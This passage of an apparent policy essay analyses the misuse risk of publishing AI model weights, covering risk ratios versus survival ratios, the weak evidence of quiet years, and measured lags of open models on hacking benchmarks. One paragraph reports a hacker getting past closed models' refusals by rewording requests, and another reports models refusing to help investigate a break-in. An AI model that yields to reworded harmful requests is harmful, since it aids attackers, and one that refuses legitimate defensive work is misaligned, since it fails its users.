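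Withholding the weights can prevent only the risk that publishing them would have added. In the running example, it removes 0.4 of the 0.5 percentage points, or 80%. The other 0.1 points remain however carefully the developer guards the weights, because 50 groups a year will still try, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. Withholding removes a share 1 − 1/R of the risk, where R is the risk ratio. That share is 90% when a release would multiply the risk by ten, but only 20% when the ratio is 1.25, as it was when another company's open model had already helped the attackers.

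The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave forecasts with a similar floor. In their median forecasts, closed weights and the other safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, leaving the risk slightly above the 0.3% baseline. Closed weights could hardly have done more than cancel the added risk. Screening could have lowered the risk below 0.3%, because it also obstructs attackers who never use AI, but the median expert evidently didn't expect it to.

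Lowering the floor therefore requires measures that work against attackers' other routes. A developer may help by giving defenders early access while keeping its weights private. If this does help, the base rate should already include the benefit.

### The weak evidence of quiet years

Suppose a developer has published a model's weights, and an analyst thinks the yearly risk of misuse is equally likely to have risen from 0.1% to 0.5% or stayed at 0.1%. A year passes.

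An attack is five times as probable under the higher risk, so if one happens, the odds go from even to 5 to 1 and the analyst should now be 83% confident in the higher risk. A quiet year is very likely under either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio is 99.5% / 99.9%, or 0.996, and it lowers the analyst's confidence in the higher risk from 50% to 49.9%. In decibels, the unit Jaynes used for evidence, the attack counts 7 for the higher risk and the quiet year less than 0.02 against it. It would take about 400 quiet years to cancel out one attack.

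This doesn't mean that the analyst is biased towards alarm. With the two risks equally likely, the chance of an attack during the year is 0.3%, so the analyst's average confidence at the end of it will be

0.3% × 83.3% + 99.7% × 49.9% = 50%

which is where it began. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule that the average of the possible later beliefs must equal the present one. A high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. The analyst can predict with 99.7% confidence that next year's evidence will be slightly reassuring, and still has no reason to feel reassured in advance.

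Reassurance builds up extremely slowly.

| Quiet years in a row | Confidence that the yearly risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 49.7% |
| 10 | 49.0% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 250 | 27% |
| 750 | 4.7% |

The last row corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 against the higher risk, a common standard for fairly strong evidence. Even if the lower risk were the true one, the chance of going 750 years without an attack would be less than half. Three years without an attack after a release are therefore almost no evidence that the release was safe, at least against a risk of this size. If the two yearly risks were instead 10% and 0.1%, it would take only about 29 years without an attack to reach the same odds.

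Small laboratory trials can also raise an estimate much more than they lower it. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, ten novices have a model and ten don't. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the model raises their success rate from 5% to 25% or does nothing. If the effect is real, the trial would miss it about 86% of the time, so a result with no significant difference should lower the analyst's confidence in the effect only from 50% to 46%. A significant result would raise it above 99%, because ten people with a model would very rarely do so much better by luck.

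## Carrying a measured effect over to a different base rate

In the running example, publishing the weights raises the yearly probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.5%. Suppose an analyst accepts this estimate but wants to apply it where the base rate is 2%, perhaps to a less deadly kind of attack or to a later year with more attempts. The analyst must assume that some measure of the effect stays the same. If the fivefold ratio stays the same, the risk after release is 10%, but if the increase of 0.4 percentage points stays the same, the risk is 2.4%.

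Doctors face this problem whenever a patient is at higher risk than the people a drug was tested on, and most of the work on it comes from medical statistics.

### One effect, four predictions

| What stays constant | Value in the running example | Calculation at a base rate of 2% | Risk with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 5 × 2% | 10% |
| Ratio of event rates | 0.005 / 0.001 = 5 | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6% |
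| Odds ratio | (0.5 / 99.5) / (0.1 / 99.9) = 5.02 | odds = 5.02 × 2/98 = 0.102; 0.102 / 1.102 | 9.3% |
| Survival ratio | 99.5 / 99.9 = 0.996 | 1 − 0.996 × 0.98 | 2.4% |

These figures use the rounded probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. If the event rate (the expected number of events per year) is multiplied by five, the new probability of a year with no events is the old probability raised to the fifth power.

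Risks, rates and odds are nearly equal for a rare event, so holding any of their ratios constant gives a similar answer, but holding the survival ratio constant gives a very different one. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the release adds about $4 billion to the expected yearly loss with a constant survival ratio and $80 billion with a constant risk ratio.

At base rates below 0.1%, the order reverses, and a constant survival ratio gives the higher risk. At a base rate of 0.01%, for example, a constant risk ratio gives a risk of 0.05% after release, while a constant survival ratio gives 0.41%. Always using the risk ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate.

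### Counting the living or the dead

In 1958 Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed choosing between these measures by whether an exposure lowers or raises the risk of an event. She proposed the risk ratio for exposures that lower it, comparing the shares of people who suffer the event with and without the exposure. For exposures that raise it, she proposed the survival ratio, which compares the shares who escape the event. Her examples, as Huitfeldt (2023) recounts in *Mindel C. Sheps*, were the polio vaccine and smoking. The vaccine can help only people who would otherwise get polio, so the natural measure is the share of them it protects. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so the natural measure is the share of them it kills.

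W. S. Abbott of the US Department of Agriculture arrived at half of this rule in 1925, with a formula for testing insect sprays. Huitfeldt, in the lecture slides *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, gives the example of a spray tested where 20% of mosquitoes die without it and 60% die with it. Its effect can be described as tripling the deaths or as halving the survivors. Where 40% die without the spray, tripling the deaths would give an impossible death rate of 120%, while halving the survivors would give 70%.

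Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, work out when Sheps's rule holds. Let p0 be the probability of the event from existing causes, and let b be the probability that a new cause would produce it. The event fails to happen only if neither produces it. If the two are independent, the chances multiply:

1 − p1 = (1 − p0)(1 − b)

where p1 is the probability with the new cause present. Dividing both sides by 1 − p0 gives

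survival ratio = (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) = 1 − b

The base rate has dropped out. In the running example b is about 0.4%, and the survival ratio is 0.996 whether the base rate is 0.1% or 2%. The result needs three assumptions:

- The new cause never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened.
- Whether the new cause would produce the event is independent of whether the existing causes do.
- The new cause is equally potent in both settings, so that b is the same.

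Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, which kills one player in six. In Los Angeles, where the trial takes place, 1% of people die of other causes during the trial, so 17.5% of the players die. In New York, 5% die of other causes. Carrying over the risk ratio of 17.5 predicts that 87.5% of players would die there. Carrying over the survival ratio of 5/6 predicts 20.8%, which is correct because, in both cities, the gun kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived.

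If a treatment lowers risk by preventing a share d of the events that would otherwise happen, then p1 = p0(1 − d), and the risk ratio is 1 − d at any base rate. Here too, d must be the same in both settings, and the treatment must never cause the event. In 2007 van der Laan and colleagues combined the two measures into the "switch relative risk", which equals the risk ratio when a treatment lowers risk and the survival ratio when it raises risk.

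The choice of measure can greatly change the predicted risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues use the example of a Covid-19 vaccine that an Israeli study linked to a small rise in myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, with a risk ratio of 3.2. For a patient whose risk is already 1%, applying that ratio gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the survival ratio from the same study gives 1.0027%. The added risk is about 800 times as large with the risk ratio. Huitfeldt and colleagues think the lower figure is more realistic because it fits the idea that about 27 people in a million have some trait that makes them react to the vaccine. They acknowledge that people already prone to myocarditis may be more likely to have the trait. They also describe their argument as purely theoretical and call for tests of whether survival ratios stay constant.

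### New routes and better attempts

These papers are about medicine and don't discuss AI. No data support applying them to the release of a model. Here a year takes the place of a patient, and the event is an attack during that year. The algebra is the same, but the assumptions must be justified separately for AI.

Suppose the model opens a new route to an attack. Fifty people who would not otherwise have tried now do, each with a 4 in 50,000 chance of success, and the groups already trying gain nothing. The newcomers add 0.004 expected events a year, however many attacks would have happened anyway. As in the roulette game, the survival ratio is constant, so the release would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, or from 2% to 2.4%.

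Suppose instead that the model improves the attempts people already make, raising each one's chance of success from 1 in 50,000 to 5 in 50,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, the effect is the same. But at 2%, the effect depends on why the base rate is higher.

| Why the base rate is 2% | Risk with release |
|---|---|
| About 1,010 groups make an attempt, instead of 50 | 9.6% |
| The same 50 groups try, and laboratory accidents add another 1.9% | 2.4% |
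| The same 50 groups try, but each already has a 20 in 50,000 chance | 2.4% if the model adds 4 in 50,000 to each chance, 9.6% if it multiplies each by five |

If the base rate is higher because there are more groups, the model helps each of them, so the expected number of events is still five times as high and the ratio of event rates should be held constant. In the second case, where the added risk comes from accidents, the model multiplies only a small part of the risk, because a better tool for attackers doesn't make accidents more likely.

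In the third case, the analyst needs to know how the model helps. Suppose it raises the chance of passing one difficult step of the attack from 20% to 100%. If these groups are more capable because they are better at some other step, the model still makes them five times as likely to succeed. But if they have already mastered the difficult step, the model doesn't help them, so even 2.4% isn't a lower limit.

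The forecasts of Parry and colleagues' panel fit this pattern. They rose about 2.3-fold for a fivefold gain in novices' success and 4.3-fold for a tenfold gain. If a share s of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed, a gain of k multiplies the total risk by 1 + (k − 1)s. The first forecast implies that s is 33% and the second that it is 37%. This agreement could be a coincidence, since the forecasts are medians of widely scattered answers, but it suggests that the panel thought AI could increase only part of the risk.

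A trial with people at a single skill level can't show whether a model adds to or multiplies their chance of success. Researchers could learn more by including two levels. Suppose a model raises novices' success at a task from 5% to 25%, and trained biologists succeed 20% of the time without it. If the survival ratio is constant across skill levels, 37% of the biologists would succeed with the model. If the odds ratio is constant, 61% would, and if the risk ratio is constant, 100% would. Even a fairly small trial could distinguish 37% from 100%.

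If the release opens an independent route to misuse, the risk it adds is nearly the same whatever the base rate, which is hard to estimate. People who disagree about whether the base rate is 0.1% or 2% can still agree that publishing the weights adds about 0.4 percentage points. If the model instead multiplies existing attempts, the same disagreement changes the added risk by a factor of about 20.

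### Why withholding doesn't behave like a safeguard

A safeguard that stops a fixed share of attacks reduces the risk by that share. If screening orders for genetic material stopped four attacks in five, whatever their origin, it would cut a risk of 0.5% to 0.1% and a risk of 2.4% to about 0.5%. The risk ratio would be 0.2 in both cases.

Withholding the weights also cuts the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% in the running example, which looks identical. But suppose the base rate is 2% and releasing the weights would open a new route to misuse. Withholding them then lowers the risk from 2.4% to 2%, a reduction of only 16%, because it removes only the new route. A developer that carried over the 80% reduction from the running example would predict a risk of about 0.5%, but withholding can't lower the risk below the 2% base rate.

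Applying Sheps's rule by direction alone can lead to this mistake, because withholding lowers the risk and the rule recommends the risk ratio for anything that lowers risk. The choice of scale should depend on the mechanism. In their fuller account, Huitfeldt and colleagues allow for a case where the absence of a treatment is enough to cause the event, and there the reciprocal of the survival ratio stays constant. Withholding fits that case, so it multiplies the chance of a year without misuse by 1/0.996, or about 1.004, at any base rate.

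They regard such cases as rare in medicine, partly for an evolutionary reason. Before penicillin existed, a gene that made people allergic to it did no harm and could persist, whereas a gene that made people fall ill without it would have died out. The direction of a drug's effect is therefore a fairly good guide to its mechanism, but this evolutionary argument doesn't apply to a developer's decisions. It is safer to work out what the release adds to a world without it, and then subtract to get the effect of withholding.

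### Interacting causes and mixed attackers

A new route may depend on the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose the model is useful only to people with access to a laboratory, and that access becomes twice as common. The base rate may double, but b will double too, so the survival ratio will change and the risk ratio will be a better guide. Huitfeldt and colleagues describe a similar problem with penicillin, because people with other allergies may be more likely to react to it. They suggest comparing people with similar general susceptibility, or calculating upper and lower bounds. For attacks, the first approach would mean making separate estimates for people with and without laboratory access.

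In the blog post *Count the living or the dead?* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman raises another difficulty, which is that an analyst may not know whether a treatment raises or lowers risk. An open release can do both, because defenders can use the model too. Colnet and colleagues give a formula that covers both effects:

p1 = p0 + (1 − p0)m_b − p0 m_g

Here m_b is the chance that the release causes an attack in a year that would otherwise have had none, and m_g is the chance that it prevents an attack that would otherwise have happened. If m_b is 0.4% and m_g is 10%, both invented values, the release raises a base rate of 0.1% to 0.49% and a base rate of 2% to 2.19%, but lowers a base rate of 5% to 4.88%. No single ratio can express this effect, because the release increases risk only when the base rate is below about 3.8% and reduces it above that. The total risks with and without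 release aren't enough to work out m_b and m_g, since many pairs of values fit the same totals, so estimating them takes separate evidence about attackers and defenders.

Attackers also differ in how much a model helps them. Suppose that ten of the 50 groups in the running example are skilled, with a 4 in 50,000 chance each, and the other 40 are novices, with a 0.25 in 50,000 chance each. The model doubles the skilled groups' chance and multiplies the novices' by 17. The expected number of events rises from 0.001 to 0.005, as before, but that factor of five depends on the mix of attackers. If 250 skilled groups and no novices make attempts, the base rate is about 2%, and the release raises it only to 3.9% because the model doubles each skilled group's chance.

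The risk ratio for a mixed group is an average of its members' risk ratios, with more weight on members who were more dangerous to begin with. The odds ratio for a mixed group need not be an average of its members' odds ratios. *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a treatment raises the risk from 20% to 40% in half of a population and from 60% to 80% in the other half. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half. For the whole population, the risk rises from 40% to 60%, and the odds ratio is 2.25, lower than in either half. Statisticians call a measure with this defect non-collapsible.

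Non-collapsibility matters little when every member's risk is small, but it can cause errors when the base rate is uncertain. Suppose an analyst's estimate of a 2% yearly risk is an average of a 10% chance that the risk is 20% and a 90% chance that it is close to zero. Applying an odds ratio of five to the average gives 9.3%. Applying it to each possibility separately gives about 56% and close to zero, which average to 5.6%. Risk ratios and survival ratios give the same answer either way, so an analyst who uses one of them can work from the mean of an uncertain base rate, provided the ratio holds across the whole range of possible base rates.

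### The dispute over whether odds ratios carry over

Some epidemiologists nevertheless hold that the odds ratio is the best measure to carry from one population to another. In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) call for researchers to stop using the risk ratio as their main measure in clinical trials. They treat an exposure such as smoking like a diagnostic test result. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked heavily, compared with 58% of people without it. If those two percentages stay fixed while the cancer becomes more common, the risk ratio falls towards 1 and the odds ratio doesn't change. They also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and found no association between a trial's odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

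Xiao and colleagues replied that pooling trials of unrelated treatments could hide a pattern within each treatment. They examined 40,243 meta-analyses (studies that combine several trials of the same question) and found that odds ratios tended to be higher where the base risk was lower. In nearly half of the meta-analyses, the correlation between the two was above 0.5 or below -0.5. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the meta-analyses had only three trials, and three unrelated pairs of numbers produce a perfect rank correlation a third of the time. Chance also makes the correlation more negative, because a control group that happens to have more bad outcomes has both a higher base risk and a lower odds ratio.

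Their theoretical objection is stronger. In a second reply, *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), Xiao, Chu and colleagues call the case for the odds ratio circular, because it assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then finds that it is. In the smoking example, holding the 77% and 58% fixed is the same as assuming a constant odds ratio. If lung cancer became more common because of some other cause, such as air pollution, smokers would make up a smaller share of the patients and the 77% would fall. A diagnostic test's result, by contrast, is a consequence of the disease, so the test's error rates can stay the same however common the disease is. A constant likelihood ratio is therefore reasonable when updating a belief on a test result, but it doesn't follow for something that causes the event.

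Huitfeldt and colleagues also prove that having the same share of people who would react to a treatment can't give two groups the same odds ratio unless the groups start with the same risk or the treatment does nothing.

In a 2022 reply, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk but not the Relative Risk*, Doi and colleagues still argue that the odds ratio should replace the risk ratio, and that researchers should convert results back into risks only to interpret them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) restates their best point, which is that a constant risk ratio can't hold across widely different base rates because no probability can exceed 100%. A risk ratio of five, for example, is impossible once the base rate is above 20%. This is a reason to doubt the risk ratio, but it doesn't show that the odds ratio is constant. A survival ratio also avoids impossible probabilities when applied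 to something that raises risk.

After comparing odds ratios and risk ratios in 20,198 meta-analyses, Xiao and colleagues concluded that neither can always be carried over to a different base rate. They recommend reporting how an effect varies with the base risk. For a model release, that would mean publishing separate estimates for several base rates and explaining what makes each one higher or lower. The choice between the two measures would matter much less, since at a base rate of 2% the predicted risk is 9.3% with the odds ratio and 10% with the risk ratio.

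## How much withholding achieves when others can release

In the running example, withholding the weights keeps the yearly risk at 0.1% instead of 0.5%, but only until somebody else publishes an equally useful model. After that, each group of attackers has a 5 in 50,000 chance of success whatever the first developer does. Withholding therefore delays the increase in risk, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do during it.

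### What a delay is worth

If the model would add the same risk every year, the calculation is short:

risk avoided ≈ added risk per year × years until someone else publishes an equal model

If a rival publishes six months later, withholding lowers the probability of an attack by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 percentage points. For an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, that reduces expected damage by $2 billion.

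A developer rarely knows how long the delay will be, so it should estimate the benefit of withholding from the mean delay rather than the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival publishes in six months and a 20% chance that nobody does for five years. The mean delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 years, so withholding avoids 0.56 points on average, nearly three times as much as a six-month delay would.

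The formula leaves out what defenders do during the delay. Suppose they get early access to the model and use it to fix enough weaknesses that, when the rival's model arrives, each group's chance of success is 4 in 50,000 instead of 5 in 50,000. That lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points. Over two years, the fixes avoid another 0.2 percentage points of risk, as much as the delay itself.

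Such a gain is more plausible for hacking than for biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while building a vaccine factory or passing a law on screening DNA orders takes years. Six months of warning about a biological capability may therefore be worth little more than the 0.2 points.

### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

A developer can later release a harmless model it wrongly withheld, but nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published. Access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, was shut off in June 2026, but SecureWorld's *Alert* points out that anyone can download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and run it locally.

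This difference can make waiting worthwhile even when publishing at once would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $2.5 billion a year, and is equally likely to add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of a $1 trillion attack or to add nothing. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, so publishing at once gains an average of $0.5 billion a year, or $2.5 billion over five years. Suppose also that six months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous. A developer that waits, and then publishes only if the model is harmless, has an even chance of gaining $2.5 billion a year for four and a half years, which averages out to about $5.6 billion in total.

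But if a rival is certain to publish an equal model in six months, the benefits and the harm both arrive then even if the developer waits, and the test results come too late to change anything. Publishing at once gains $0.25 billion more than waiting over those six months. So irreversibility is a strong reason for caution when no one else is close to publishing the same capability, but a much weaker one otherwise. The example leaves out any use that defenders make of the six months, and it assumes that the developer is sure of its rival's plans, which is rare.

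### How far open models trail closed ones

The best available guide to the delay is how long open models have recently taken to match closed ones, which several groups measured in 2026.

For hacking, the most detailed public account is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had found lags of six to ten months.

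The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a statistical method to estimate models' abilities from the tasks they solved and how hard those tasks were. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, while its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into indexes, including one for hacking. In October, its *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

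*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Measured by | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
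| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days |

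In the running example, delays between 64 days and seven months would avoid between 0.07 and 0.23 percentage points.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tasks, since open models seem to fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong on tests while generalizing less well. AISI is more cautious, because it had fewer long tests than short ones and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan.

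Measured lags are also shorter on public tests than on private ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those without. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model towards a test they can see.

The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. A lag measured at release is therefore shorter than the average lag over the year.

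The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only those available to the public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Counting private models would lengthen the lag, and the longer figure better indicates how much time a developer's chosen partners could have had. The lag could also be shorter, because AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models by making no special effort to get the best out of them. Attackers may make that effort, and they can also afford more attempts with open models, since a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Opus models.

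If a developer withholds the weights of one of the best closed models, a reasonable estimate is that this delays the open release of similar hacking ability by four to seven months. AISI warns against extending its result to other abilities, so there is no comparable estimate for biology. The delay would be shorter for a developer that trails the closed models. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, and Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights of Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be better at hacking, at the end of July. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, the delay would have been about six weeks.

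A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability between the two models. In one Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6, released in February, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced in April, did so 181 times. A model that matched Opus 4.6 in June was therefore four months behind, but it lacked most of the ability that worried people.

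### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on sale. Instead, it gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). AISI reported that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, and that it did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anthropic was choosing between limited access and a commercial service and was not considering open weights, so the episode shows what limited access can achieve, but not the full difference between withholding and publishing weights.

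Z.ai published GLM-5.2 ten weeks later. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as rivaling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. GLM-5.2 compared less well in CAISI's tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far it gets towards a complete attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that, on the same benchmark, Mythos Preview managed to run its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model tested in the same way did so on any.

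On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

| Model | Announced or published | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
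|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's setup may have differed from CAISI's, so the last score isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the best open models had clearly closed most of the gap with Mythos Preview in one summer.

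*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai limited the model to vetted security partners for two weeks before releasing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have a lasting requirement that organizations register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, saying its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Axios reported that the AI company Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. By the running example's figures, a two-week delay lowers the probability of misuse by about 0.015 percentage points, so nearly all its value would have to come from the flaws the partners repaired.

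Outside tests after the release broadly supported Z.ai's account of the model's strength. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that in Anthropic's tests it came close to the model Anthropic had restricted in April. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in concluding that open models are dangerous, but others also ranked GLM-5.3 above earlier open models. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open model. The security firm Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak.

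Defenders with Mythos Preview therefore had a head start of a little under five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software in that time.

That number overstates what restricting the model achieved, because defenders would have found some of the flaws anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. A commercial release would also have let more defenders, as well as more attackers, search for flaws. The restriction's benefit is the flaws that defenders repaired before attackers could have found them, and nobody has counted those.

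After someone finds a flaw, developers still have to write a repair and users have to install it. In an experiment that Epoch AI published on October 29, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from repairs that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet sent to users. It produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Once attackers have a model like this, they can use a published repair to find the flaw and exploit it on any computer that hasn't received the repair. A head start therefore protects only the users who have installed the updates by the time it ends.

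### When the comparison keeps moving

Judging each release against existing models lets small increases in risk compound. Suppose each new model multiplies the yearly risk by 1.2. A rule that allows any release adding no more than 25% to the existing risk would approve every one, but after ten releases the risk would be 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the original. In the running example, it would rise from 0.1% to 0.62%, which is higher than the 0.5% that would follow the single release considered earlier.

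In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI for relying partly on comparisons with existing models when it decided to publish gpt-oss. They call that approach a "moving target" and note that, within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They want shared standards that set conditions for release at each level of capability.

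A fixed baseline would change the verdict. Suppose open models were not allowed to raise the risk above twice what it was before the first release. If each release raises the risk by 20%, the first three pass, because 1.2³ is 1.73, but the fourth fails, because 1.2⁴ is 2.07.

The usual reply is that withholding a model prevents no misuse if people can already get one that is just as useful for it. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026, four weeks after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. A general index can't show whether Kimi is at least as good at the dangerous tasks. If it is, and the two models are equally easy to use, withholding Ergo would have protected nobody. Measuring Ergo against a fixed baseline would still attribute to it risk that Kimi and earlier models had already created.

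Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026). He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their defenses instead. He cites a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten requests in total, and the hacker got past each refusal by rewording the request. If a monitored service stops so little misuse, keeping the weights private achieves less than the running example assumes. If the service alone raised each group's chance to 3 in 50,000, withholding the weights for six months would avoid 0.1 points instead of 0.2.

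But Uren's evidence is about ordinary break-ins. It doesn't show that closed services would fail as often to stop someone planning an attack on a power grid. The advice to strengthen defenses is also a reason to value delay, since that work takes time.

The reply has its own weakness when developers decide at about the same time. Suppose two companies have equal models and the risk will be 0.5% if either publishes and 0.1% if neither does. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk if the other is going to publish. If both publish for this reason, together they raise the risk by 0.4 percentage points, while each counts its own contribution as zero.

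The benefit of withholding depends on how likely the other company is to publish if the first one doesn't. If that probability is q, withholding avoids 0.4 × (1 − q) points a year, which is 0.04 points when q is 90% and 0.16 when it is 60%. A company that treats its rival's release as certain assumes that its own restraint has no influence on the rival, which may be true of a distant competitor but not of one that is watching what the company does.

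Comparing a model with existing ones is the right way to estimate what a single developer's decision will change. A fixed baseline is more useful to a government, or to a group of developers acting together, because they can influence the whole series of releases. Developers could report both. In the ten-step example, the last developer would report that its model adds 0.10 points to the yearly risk and that the ten models together have added 0.52.

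## Using the estimate to decide on a release

To decide whether to publish a model's weights, a developer or a government has to set the added risk against what people gain from the release:

net benefit of publishing = benefits of open weights over a safeguarded service − added probability × harm

The first term is smaller than the model's total value. If a model is worth $100 billion a year to its users, and a monitored service would give them $90 billion of that, only the other $10 billion counts in favor of publishing. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, lists several such benefits in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*: more organizations can take part in AI research, a few large companies have less control over the market, and users can keep their data to themselves.

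For the second term, suppose the attack in the running example would kill a million people. Publishing the weights raises the attack's yearly probability by 0.4 percentage points, which adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. Comparing deaths with money requires a dollar value for each death. At $1 million each, a million deaths come to the $1 trillion of damage used in earlier examples, and at $10 million each they come to $10 trillion.

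| Added yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Cost at $1 million per death | Cost at $10 million per death | Decision if open weights bring $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 points | 400 | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | Publish |
| 0.4 points | 4,000 | $4 billion | $40 billion | Depends on the value per death |
| 4 points | 40,000 | $40 billion | $400 billion | Withhold |

A tenfold error in the added probability is therefore enough to change the decision. A developer that is unsure which row is right also can't just use the middle one. If it thinks the three rows are equally likely, the average increase is 1.48 points, which costs $14.8 billion a year at $1 million per death. At that value, the developer would publish if it used the middle row but withhold if it used the average.

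If the benefits and harm from releasing a model arrive at a steady rate, a rival's early release of an equivalent model reduces both totals but doesn't change which is larger.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared a world where a model with that ability has open weights to one where no such model does and closed models have good safeguards.

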